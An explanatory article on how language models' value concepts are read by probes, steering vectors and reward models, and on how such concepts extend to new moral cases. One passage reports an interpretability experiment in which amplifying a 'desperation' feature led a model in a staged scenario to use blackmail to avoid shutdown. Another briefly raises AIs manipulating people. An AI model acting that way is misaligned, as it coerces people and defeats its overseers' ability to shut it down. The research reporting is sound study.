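# How value concepts learned by AI models extend to new and unprecedented moral situations

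## Value concepts inside language models and how they are read

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, most of which was written by people about people's lives. During training, they form internal representations of what a text is about. A value concept is a representation of a morally relevant notion, such as harm, fairness or welfare. The representation of harm, for example, varies with whether the text describes a harm. Researchers can detect value concepts, measure them and to some degree alter them, but they know much less about how the concepts extend to situations unlike the ones the model learned from.

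A model might learn "harm" from stories in which people are beaten, robbed, poisoned or abandoned. An operator might then ask it whether to delete a running simulation of a human mind to free up disk space. This case has some of the usual features of harm, such as a subject with plans and an act that ends them. But it involves no body or injury, perhaps no pain, and there may be a backup from last week. The model will give an answer, and any tool that measures its harm concept will return a number. Judging whether to trust either one requires knowing what the concept consists of inside the model and how the tool measures it.

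### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, with 2,048 numbers in a small model and more in larger ones. These numbers are the model's activations, and researchers treat each list as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, moving a point in one direction makes it represent something more harmful, while moving it in another makes it represent something more polite.

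Finding a direction takes labeled examples, and many studies borrow their labels from Moral Foundations Theory, an account in moral psychology associated with Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt. The theory holds that people's moral judgments draw on a handful of innate concerns:

- care/harm
- fairness/cheating
- loyalty/betrayal
- authority/subversion
- sanctity/degradation
- liberty/oppression, a later addition

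Moral foundations theory groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Psychologists dispute this scheme. One rival theory reduces moral judgment to perceived harm between people, and another divides morality into seven domains of cooperation. Experiments on language models mostly use the foundations as labels for the kinds of things people moralize about, and these labels don't imply any moral judgment about simulated minds.

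Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used five of the six (all but liberty) and the simplest recipe for a direction, the difference of means. They fed a model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, recorded the activations *h* at the last token, and subtracted one average from another:

*v* = (mean of *h* over the positive cases) − (mean of *h* over the negative cases)

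For care, the positive cases are scenarios about care and harm, and the negative cases are scenarios from the other moral foundations or breaches of social convention. The choice of negative cases matters as much as the choice of positive ones, because a harm direction built against neutral sentences might track unpleasantness in general.

To score a new text *x*, one takes the dot product of the direction with the text's activations, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

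score(*x*) = *v* · *h*(*x*), with the verdict "harm" if the score exceeds a threshold *t*

Suppose each text is represented by only two numbers, and the harmful cases average (3, 1) while the harmless ones average (1, 1). Then *v* is (2, 0), and the point halfway between the averages scores 4, a natural threshold. A new case at (2.5, 9) scores 5, so the formula labels it "harm". Its second number is far from those of the training cases, which were all near 1, but this doesn't affect the score because the second number in *v* is zero. If the second number happens to track how unlike an ordinary person the subject is, the formula gives a case about a simulated mind the same score as a case about a neighbor with the same first number. That may be right or wrong, but the training cases provide no evidence either way.

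Yu and colleagues tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. They used seven base models, which had learned only to predict text and had no training as assistants. The scores separated the labeled posts from the comparison posts in all 35 combinations of model and foundation, so these concepts don't come from later training. The separation was sometimes weak, with a lowest reported AUC of 0.55. AUC is the chance that a random labeled post scores higher than a random comparison post, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

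### Probes, steering vectors and features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept. The difference of means with a threshold is a simple probe, but more often an algorithm learns the weights. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained one linear probe for each of the six foundations and took its weights as the foundation's direction. The six directions were distinct but pointed partly the same way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. They showed no sign of forming the individualizing and binding groups, but with only six foundations the test had too little power to detect them. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so many different directions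 could sort those sentences perfectly and still classify other texts differently.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, in order to change what it does:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. When Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along their foundation vectors, the models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. It is still unclear why such a crude operation works, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges.

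It would be convenient if the direction that best detects a concept were also the one that best changes behavior. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference of means, *I* is the identity matrix, and Σ measures how widely examples of the same class scatter. A small λ discounts the dimensions in which they scatter a lot, which helps a classifier, while a very large λ gives the difference of means. The comparison held constant how much each direction disturbed the model on unrelated text. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. Neither concept is a moral one, so extending the result to harm is a guess, but there is no obvious reason for harm to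 be an exception.

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders work from the other end. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors out of a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*h*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*h*)*d*₂ + …, with nearly all the weights *f* at zero and *b* a constant

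The dictionary vectors *d* are features, whose meanings are not specified in advance. People name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In one of Meta's Llama models, Yu and colleagues found that care was split between features for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. This complicates the case of the simulated mind, since a sudden deletion might involve neither. The field turned to such features because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated meanings, but Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) now dispute that view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A newer tool works without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from those words.

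### Reward models

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. To build one, they usually take a language model, replace its output layer with a scoring layer that turns the final activations into a single number *r*, and train it on pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. In the standard setup, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make these predictions fit the recorded preferences. The scoring layer is typically just a dot product, so it is very similar to a probe, except that training also changes the activations it takes as input.

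Developers then train an assistant to earn high scores, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier outputs. As Byrnes (2025) explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, they add the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on the sort of behavior its training data covered. Anything that differs systematically from a model's or probe's training cases is out of distribution for it.

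### Representation, readout and behavior

Probes and scoring layers are both readouts, which turn activations into a score or verdict. Developers increasingly want readouts because a model's written reasoning may leave out something important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

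A wrong result about the simulated mind can come from the representation, the readout or the behavior. Suppose that deleting the simulated person really would be a harm. The representation fails if the activations for "delete the simulated person" don't differ in any relevant way from those for "delete the log file". The readout fails if the activations do differ, but a probe fitted to beatings and thefts returns a low score for harm. A better probe would not fix a failure of behavior, in which the model represents the deletion as harmful, an accurate probe confirms this, and the model carries out the deletion anyway because the operator asked.

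Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found that these can differ within the same model. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and kept the 227 that passed a check by five annotators. Some pairs differed by a moral standard, others by a standard of prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and others involved no judgment of conduct. After five example sentences, each of the 14 models tested classified 81 to 92% of the prompts under the same standard as the annotators.

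The sparse-autoencoder features that had seemed to represent moral concepts responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt and much less to what the phrase described. A researcher who relied on such a feature could get a low reading for the simulated mind simply because the description lacked the word.

The models' verdicts came largely from components that handle every kind of evaluation. Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, contributed as much to judgments of rudeness or imprudence as to moral judgments. In eight models, Liga and colleagues removed or swapped the direction that carries the moral category. This usually weakened the preference for the better phrase, but only by 2 to 11%, which suggests that the models made little use of the moral category they represented.

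Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give a simpler case in *Circuits Updates*, an informal note from Anthropic. When asked the color of grass, a model activated two features that both looked like "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect because that feature mainly served to write color codes for web pages. The researchers found the same pattern among features for desperation in a staged scenario where an assistant could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Several features looked alike, and amplifying just one of them made the model use blackmail.

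Each kind of experiment is sensitive to some of these failures and blind to others:

| Experiment | Failure it can detect | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the model for a verdict, or watch what it does | Wrong behavior | Whether the model lacks the concept or has it and does not use it |
| Apply an existing probe to new cases | Wrong readout | Whether the activations hold the answer in a form that the probe misses |
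| Train a fresh probe on the new cases | A distinction missing from the representation, at least in linear form | Whether the model uses the distinction, and whether the probe found it or some cue that goes with the labels |
| Add, remove or swap a direction or feature | A representation with no influence on behavior | Whether another layer, direction or strength would have had one |
| Compare a reward model's scores for two answers | Wrong ranking | Whether the activations or the scoring layer is at fault |

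### Making a value concept the goal

Some alignment researchers would go beyond reading an AI's value concepts and make one of them its goal. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the AI's concept for whatever people want it to pursue, finding the process it uses to search for plans, and rewiring that search to aim at the concept. The proposal assumes that the AI has a general search process that developers can re-aim, and that the target is, or can be built from, natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different learners would form because the structure of the world favors them. In the version that Byrnes describes, developers locate "human flourishing" among the AI's concepts, mark it as very strongly desired, and keep later learning from weakening that desire. The attraction is that developers don't have to define flourishing or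 hope that training instills it as a goal, since the AI has already learned the concept from human text. Rohin Shah, replying to Wentworth, doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a search process.

If this could be done, the result would depend heavily on new cases. A capable agent considers plans that nobody has tried, some involving technologies or beings absent from its training, and its concept's response to each plan would determine what it pursues. If a probe misjudges the simulated mind, a monitor gets one bad reading, but an agent whose goal contains the same mistake acts on it. Wentworth himself warned that the target may break down when the AI's picture of the world changes. Byrnes has grown more pessimistic since he first proposed his version in 2023. He argues that a person who wonders whether some strange scenario counts as flourishing can keep consulting their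 own moral reactions, while the AI would have only a loose bundle of associations, which will conflict over whether to favor a plan in strange cases.

One reader replied that models such as Claude already reason about fairly unfamiliar scenarios using moral intuitions absorbed from human text and later training, and that people too get much of their morality from culture. Byrnes had already pointed out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a sensible answer about a science-fiction scenario is weak evidence about anything truly new. By that standard, the simulated mind may not be much of a test, since novels and films have depicted the deletion of simulated minds for decades.

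## What makes a moral situation new, and what counts as judging it correctly

A moral situation can be new in only one way. Nobody has ever deleted a simulated human mind, for example, but the idea is familiar from fiction. Situations can be new in at least five ways, and a value concept that works for one kind of novelty may fail for another.

### Five kinds of novelty

Unfamiliar wording is the mildest kind of novelty. Suppose a foreman locks the night shift inside a warehouse so that nobody leaves early, and the incident log reads "management retained personnel on site for the full rostered period". The workers went through the same thing under either description, so the verdict should be the same. In practice, judging from the log is harder because official language tends to drop facts as well as change words, and this log leaves out the lock.

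A new combination of familiar factors is harder. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Stuart Armstrong, formerly an AI safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines an AI that is both police officer and social worker. Its training includes cases where it made people happy and no law was at issue, and cases where it enforced the law and nobody recorded anyone's happiness. It then meets a busker without a permit who is cheering up a whole street. Both factors are familiar, but they never conflicted in training, so the AI has not learned how to weigh them against each other. It might learn to do so by, for example, inferring that its programmers approved of both happiness and law enforcement, then considering which they would approve of more here.

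Some cases involve a new kind of subject. *Beyond the human training distribution*, also by Armstrong, describes an AI chief executive trained on decisions that raised or lowered the share price. It has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company folds, but the shareholders own the only ones left and gain a great deal of status, as the AI had planned. That shareholders could profit from a share price of zero is surprising but not morally puzzling, since one can try to add up their gains and losses. Whether anyone should make such bears is a moral question that few people have considered. People would judge it by analogy with pets, servants or the use of human tissue, and Armstrong concedes that their verdict may depend on which analogy they reach first.

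The world can also change so that features that always occurred together no longer do. Before the 20th century, doctors took death to mean that the heart had stopped. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a police AI with that concept would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to occur together, so nobody had to decide which of them mattered. The transplant patient is an ordinary human being and every word in the description is familiar, but the old definition wrongly classifies the patient as dead.

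Finally, a case may come up because a search process picked it for its high score. An AI that measures happiness by counting statements of happiness might search a million plans and choose a program that prints "I am happy" forever. Suppose its measure is wrong about one plan in ten thousand. A random check of a hundred plans will probably find no errors, but the full million will contain about a hundred, and the plans scored too high will tend to rank near the top. Armstrong argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that any optimizing AI will search the weird edges of its goals in this way, though how hard real systems will search is disputed.

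### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong describes all of this in one framework. Model splintering happens when an agent's picture of the world changes and the features on which it built its concepts or goals no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation repairs this by extending the concept to the new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, hold that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features and can therefore splinter.

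This does little damage when a concept is purely descriptive. A psychologist who decides that people with severe amnesia have a different kind of happiness has just added a category. But if an AI with the goal of increasing happiness makes the same decision, it may sacrifice the happiness of people with amnesia to other goals.

Armstrong's toy formalism treats a model of the world as three things:

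*M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*)

*F* is the set of features, *E* the set of environments the model covers, and *Q* a probability distribution over how the features go together. A refined model *M*\* covers at least the same ground with better features or predictions. A map *q* takes each of its environments back to the old one it looks like when one ignores the new features. If *R* is a reward function defined on the old features, a new reward function *R*\* carries it over as long as

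*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every environment *e* that the old model covered

In the death example, the old model has one relevant feature, a stopped heart, and *R* gives −1 for each death. The refined model adds brain death. The two features agree in all the old cases, so "−1 per stopped heart" and "−1 per dead brain" both match *R* exactly in those cases, as does any mixture that puts weight α on the heart and 1 − α on the brain. During a transplant, when the heart has stopped but the brain is alive, the three versions give −1, 0 and −α, and the old cases don't determine which is correct.

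Without some restriction on how a goal can be carried over to new situations, every goal would splinter all the time, because a rule like "count every death except the next one" also fits everything so far. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" ways of carrying a goal over, which roughly means simple ones. This restriction matters a lot because what is simple depends on the features one starts with. He notes that adding temperature as a new feature can lead to a different result from adding the deviation from normal temperature.

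*Reward splintering for AI design* also gives a measure of how badly a goal has splintered:

∑ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(∑ *f*(*r*) *r*)

*r* ranges over the possible readings of the goal. The weight *f*(*r*) is larger for readings that are simple and fit the labeled examples, and *m*(*r*) is the highest expected score the agent could get by pursuing *r* alone. Suppose two readings each have weight ½. One plan scores 10 on the first reading and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 6 on both. Pursuing either reading alone yields 10, so the first term is 10. The compromise is the best single plan for the mixture, averaging 6 while the others average 5, so the measure is 10 − 6 = 4. If some plan scored 10 on both readings, the measure would be 0, however much the readings disagreed about other cases. The measure therefore counts only disagreements that affect what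 the agent should do. When it exceeds some threshold, the agent should become cautious or ask people for more labels.

In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong told Filan that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. The formalism is general enough that one can easily build toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails.

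Suppose an image classifier learns to separate pictures of a 0 above a 0 from pictures of a 1 above a 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would work just as well for telling the pictures apart. Unlabeled pictures of a 0 above a 1 show which features actually vary separately. Similarly, an AI could learn from reading about transplant surgery, without any moral labels, that features that once occurred together in "death" can now occur separately, but it still wouldn't know which of them should count as death.

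According to Armstrong, a splintered concept sometimes has only one proper successor. Energy before relativity has one clear successor in energy after relativity, while temperature has two, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of warmth. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is sharp, which it wouldn't be if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. People derived the neat principle of legal equality from messy and contradictory feelings about fairness, and another society with the same feelings might have derived a different principle.

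If several successors remain, Armstrong suggests mixing them conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. In the example with three plans, this rules out the two that score 0 on one reading (the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity) and selects the compromise. Filan objected that two extensions may be exact opposites. One might always score a high bank balance as good, while the other scores it as good only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and scores a low balance as good after that. Armstrong replied that one can ignore a reversal if there is no evidence for it, but conceded that mixing doesn't really work for values that are truly opposed. There is evidence for some moral reversals. For example, if a dying patient asks for a lethal injection, one respectable extension of "care" requires it and another forbids it.

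### Whether current models can extend values

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2026 in a series of posts on value generalization, by which he means correctly extending human values to situations that neither the AI nor any person has seen. He has a stake in the answer because he is raising money to work on the problem. The second part of the theory in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) lists investment or grants and a small research team among its inputs.

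The series distinguishes three ways for a system to deal with new cases:

- Naive generalization applies the existing categories further afield without revising them. A classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will call a husky in snow a wolf.
- In guided generalization, people keep correcting the system, so the judgment about new cases comes from them.
- Explicit generalization would mean that the system extends its concepts robustly by itself, much as people do.

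Armstrong thinks people judge a new moral situation in roughly three steps. They notice that their usual concepts don't fit, pick out the ones that really apply, and weigh those to reach a verdict. Language models are good at the weighing. They can compare what different ethical traditions imply and set out the pros and cons. But this is of little use if the concepts don't fit the case, and Armstrong claims that models often fail to detect when they don't.

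Armstrong's example adapts an old story in which Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response. Armstrong retold it to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models without naming the bird. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this individual, being small, pale and a bit stupid, isn't really human. Another listener says it would be wrong to exclude him. Claude agreed with the second listener, on the grounds that small and pale people are still people. Its response noted the resemblance to the Diogenes story and advised the objector to use a plucked bird next time, but did not raise the possibility that the small, pale individual was a bird.

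This result is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt to one model. Armstrong admits that "fellow" was misleading, and he reports no human answers for comparison. Many people would probably miss the chicken too. A commenter added that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, whereas the model had only a few words to go on. Still, the failure is serious if it is common. If a model misunderstands what "retained personnel" means in the warehouse log, careful reasoning will lead it to a sensible verdict about something that didn't happen.

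Armstrong also makes a much broader claim, that language models lack strong generalization of any kind and mostly remix their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, since the training data contained no proofs of them.

But mathematicians can check a proof, and a system can try one idea after another until something passes. Armstrong stresses that values have no such test. An AI can correct its physics against the world, and may drop the concept "human" if describing things as atoms gives better predictions, but no experiment will show it that it has extended "harm" wrongly. He also says that his program doesn't depend on models being poor at generalizing, and agrees with a commenter that values don't automatically generalize along with capabilities. So the mathematical results undercut the idea that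 models can't handle anything new, but they don't show in which direction a model will extend a value when several are open to it. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), the AI researcher known as davidad is more hopeful, judging that current systems understand human values well enough to be probably "in the right basin", though not yet flawless.

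### Four standards of correctness

To say that a model has extended a concept wrongly, one needs some idea of what extending it rightly would be. Suppose a model answers that deleting the simulated mind is a serious harm. It could be correct in at least four senses:

- Present verdicts: most people, asked today, would agree.
- Reflective verdicts: people would agree after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking it through.
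- Independent truth: it is a serious harm, whatever anyone thinks or would come to think.
- No fact of the matter: nothing settles the question, so the answer is at best one acceptable choice among several.

People's present verdicts are the easiest standard of correctness to apply, but the least satisfying. Many people have no view about simulated minds until they are surveyed, and the wording of the question may then produce their answer. This standard also counts moral progress as error. Armstrong's favorite example of a successful extrapolation is the one from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the signers of the Declaration of Independence would presumably have called wrong in 1776.

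An independent moral truth would avoid this, but people could only try to find it through their own moral judgments, which may be unreliable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what follows for AI from arguments that use the evolutionary origins of human values to cast doubt on them. If evolution gave people strong feelings about bodily injury because those feelings helped them survive, then the fact that a model's harm concept matches those feelings in cases involving simulated minds is weak evidence that the concept is correct.

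Someone can believe there is no fact of the matter about a moral question and still reject some answers to it. Armstrong asks whether a being with no continuous experience or sense of identity could be happy, and says the question has no answer, so people will have to choose one. He adds that statues of happy people clearly shouldn't count. Similarly, he says there may be no single best way to get uncoerced, well-informed feedback from people, but there are many terrible ways. On this view, a test can still be used to reject the terrible answers, but it shouldn't rank the rest.

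### Reflective equilibrium

The standard of reflective verdicts requires an account of reflection. The usual one is reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls named in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, which are made in circumstances suited to moral thinking, and looks for principles that would explain and extend them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments agree.

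Killing a neighbor harms her, deleting a log file harms nobody, and cheating a widow out of her savings harms her. The principle "harm is injury to a living body" fits the first two judgments but not the third. Most people are surer about the widow than about the principle, so they would replace the principle with something like "harm sets back a subject's experiences or plans". This new principle implies that deleting the simulated mind is a grave harm if there is no backup, and that if there is a backup from last week, the subject loses a week. We can check this against our judgment about a person who permanently loses a week of memories. If that seems much less bad than death, we can keep the principle for now. If the restored copy seems to be somebody else, we need to revise the principle to address what makes a subject the same subject.

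*The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method, which only systematizes a person's existing judgments, from a wide version, which also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Even the narrow version extends judgments to areas where the person wasn't confident at first, as a value concept must in a new case. Rawls didn't assume that anyone ever reaches a final equilibrium, or that there is only one. Two people who start from slightly different judgments, or give up different ones along the way, may end with different answers about the simulated mind.

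### Carlsmith's argument that extending concepts is philosophy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith connects this method to AI in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He works on Claude's values at Anthropic, though the essay gives only his own views. He argues that a person's intuitions and habits cover a limited range of cases, rather like training data. When philosophers test a theory of knowledge or right action on strange examples, they are working out how to go beyond that range. AIs will face decisions unlike any that humans are used to, so they will have to do this kind of philosophy too, often without being able to ask for help.

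Carlsmith then asks whether there is one correct way to extend value concepts to new cases, using medical experiments on pigs as an example. Different value systems lead to different verdicts on these experiments, but he thinks the same value system can too, depending on how one extends its concepts. Suppose someone is sure that it is wrong to cause a person agony for a small benefit. They could extend this by asking who else can feel agony, which brings in pigs, or by asking who else belongs to the community whose members owe each other such restraint, which probably leaves pigs out. Typical human cases fit both methods, because the victims can suffer and also belong to the community. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that nothing objective favors either method, and that people would still care a great deal which one an AI used, because one of them is in some sense "ours". People may not even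 be able to say what their own method is.

If that is right, teaching an AI to extend moral concepts is more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might converge. Carlsmith therefore refers to "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. He expects that advanced AIs will eventually be capable of it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it.

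Humans don't share one philosophical method. Carlsmith grants this and treats "whose philosophy?" as a version of the old question "aligned to whom?", which he leaves open. One commenter thought he moved on too quickly, arguing that philosophers disagree so much that a good deal of human philosophy must be wrong, and that developers would have to either impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole spread of traditions, neither of which is attractive. Another commenter warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, since philosophers such as Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan have criticized the method. According to these critics, a model could follow it fully and still have only made its prejudices consistent.

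### Whether borderline cases matter less

Carlsmith also offers some reassurance that as it becomes less clear whether a concept covers a case, the answer often matters less. Someone who values life might come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation and wonder if it is alive. Perhaps there is no answer, or perhaps the pattern counts as alive, but the features that make it a borderline case also leave it with less of what makes life valuable.

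This works when the missing features are the ones that matter morally. A self-replicating pattern has no experiences, no projects and nobody who would miss it, so a mistake about whether it is "alive" does little harm. The simulated mind is borderline because it lacks a body, but bodies may have little to do with why harming people is wrong. Likewise, women were a borderline case of "all men" in 1776, but that did not make their rights matter any less.

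Uncertainty about a case is also different from a small stake in it, though both can feel like "an unclear case". If the simulated mind certainly has a hundredth of a person's moral weight, deleting one is a minor matter, though a billion of them in a data center would together weigh as much as ten million people. If there is an even chance that it has full weight or none, deleting a single one is a serious gamble. People also seem to keep caring about borderline cases. As Armstrong remarked to Filan, some of the biggest fights over human rights are about embryos and fetuses.

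Carlsmith himself gives a counterexample. He thinks the line between manipulating someone and legitimately persuading them is blurry, but that it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated humanity. Such AIs would constantly meet unclear cases, because they could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser can. Asking people may not help, because the situation could be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. The AI may also know that one way of putting the question will get a yes and another a no, so it can't ask without choosing the answer. The reassurance therefore holds for some borderline cases and fails for others, and we can't tell which are which without knowing why the concept matters, which is itself in doubt.

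### What tests can measure when people disagree

Experiments on value concepts almost never state which standard they use, but their design usually reveals it:

| Kind of test | What it typically compares | What it can measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward models on new comparisons | Scores with raters' preferences | Agreement with the present verdicts of those raters |
| Probes on unfamiliar data | Probe outputs with human labels | Agreement with the present verdicts of the labelers |
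| Steering in new situations | Behavior with and without the added direction | Whether behavior moves as intended, by the grader's present verdict |
| Moral dilemmas | A model's trade-offs with people's, or with its own in related cases | Present verdicts, and the consistency that reflection also demands |
| Similarity judgments | Which cases a model and people group together | Present agreement about what resembles what, not about what is right |
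| Questions about animals, aliens and digital minds | Answers across matched or reworded cases, sometimes with surveys | Consistency, and present verdicts where people have any |
| Representations of pain across subjects | Activations for humans with those for other beings | What the model treats as alike, which no standard can grade by itself |

None of these tests measures independent moral truth. Researchers could, in principle, test a model against people's reflective verdicts. They would give people the facts and the best opposing arguments, let them think for a week, and score the model against what they say afterwards. This would be slow and expensive, and the researchers would have to decide which arguments are best.

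The choice of standard matters more for some kinds of novelty than for others. When only the wording changes, all four standards require the verdict to stay the same, so a researcher can test for this without taking a view on ethics. The death of a transplant patient is nearly as easy a case, since hardly anyone who knows the facts would defend the old definition of death. With new kinds of subject, the standards give different verdicts, and a single accuracy figure can hide which standard the researcher used.

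Disagreement among people needs similar care. Suppose 60 of 100 people call the deletion a harm and 40 don't. If a test treats the majority verdict as the right answer, a model that outputs "harm" with complete certainty gets full marks, and one that accurately estimates a 60% chance that a given person would agree gets no extra credit. It is better to keep the whole distribution and check why people disagree. If the same people answer differently a week later, much of the split is noise. If they converge once they learn that there was a backup, they disagreed about the facts. If they understand the case perfectly and still disagree, collecting more labels won't settle the question.

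Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't spelled out from preferences that are undefined. An AI can resolve the first kind by asking, but it has to handle the ambiguity of the second kind another way. When preferences are undefined, a test should accept any answer that informed people defend, as well as an honest report that they are divided. It should still mark down answers that almost nobody would defend, such as treating the simulated mind as a log file because the operator called it one.

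## Whether ordinary cases settle what a concept says about strange ones

Probes, reward models and re-aimed goals all take their value concepts from cases that people have already judged or written about. The argument that such cases can't settle a verdict on something like the simulated mind has three premises:

1. Many different concepts fit the same training cases.
2. Some of these concepts give different verdicts on other cases.
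3. Nothing in the training cases favors the intended concept over its rivals.

If all three are true, the verdict on a strange case depends on something else, such as luck or which rules the algorithm learns most easily. Philosophers call this underdetermination. W. V. Quine popularized a related point, that two models can make the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures.

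Machine learning researchers usually call it underspecification when training data fit several models that make different predictions on new cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. Predictors that did equally well on held-out data from the training domain behaved very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposed measuring underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions outside it.

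### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, one for how much the subject of a text suffers and one for how human it looks. In the training data, every harm case is about a suffering person, at (1, 3), and every harmless case is about something like a parked car, at (0, 0). The difference of means is

*v* = (1, 3) − (0, 0) = (1, 3)

The midpoint between the two averages, (0.5, 1.5), scores 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, which becomes the threshold. Suffering people score 10 and parked cars score 0, so the probe classifies all its training cases correctly.

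A suffering animal at (1, 0) scores only 1, so the probe misses it. A human-like doll that feels nothing, at (0, 3), scores 9, so the probe flags it as harmed. The probe relies mostly on human likeness because the two groups are further apart on that coordinate. "Harm is suffering" and "harm is whatever happens to something human-looking" fit the labels equally well.

We can then add cases that have only one of the two features, until half of the harm cases are suffering animals and half of the harmless cases are dolls. The averages move to (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), the direction becomes (1, 0), and the threshold drops to 0.5.

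| Case | Position | Score before (threshold 5) | Score after (threshold 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering person | (1, 3) | 10, harm | 1, harm |
| Parked car | (0, 0) | 0, no harm | 0, no harm |
| Suffering animal | (1, 0) | 1, no harm | 1, harm |
| Unfeeling doll | (0, 3) | 9, harm | 0, no harm |

With this method, a few separating cases aren't enough to correct the mistakes. If animals make up a share *p* of the harm cases and dolls the same share of the harmless ones, the direction is (1, 3(1 − 2*p*)), and both mistakes persist until *p* passes 4/9. When *p* is 10%, an animal scores 1, well below the threshold of 4.1. A classifier that had to sort every training case correctly would need only one animal and one doll in its training data to get both kinds of case right, though it could still give human likeness some weight.

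The separating cases also fix only the confusion they were chosen for. If we add a third coordinate for having a living body, which is 1 for the people and animals and 0 for the cars and dolls, the improved training set gives the direction (1, 0, 1) and a threshold of 1. A suffering simulated mind has no living body, so it scores exactly 1, which is the threshold. A houseplant also scores 1, because it has a living body and, we assume, no suffering. To make the probe handle simulated minds, someone would have to think of this feature in advance and find cases where it varies separately from suffering.

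### The same effect in real probes

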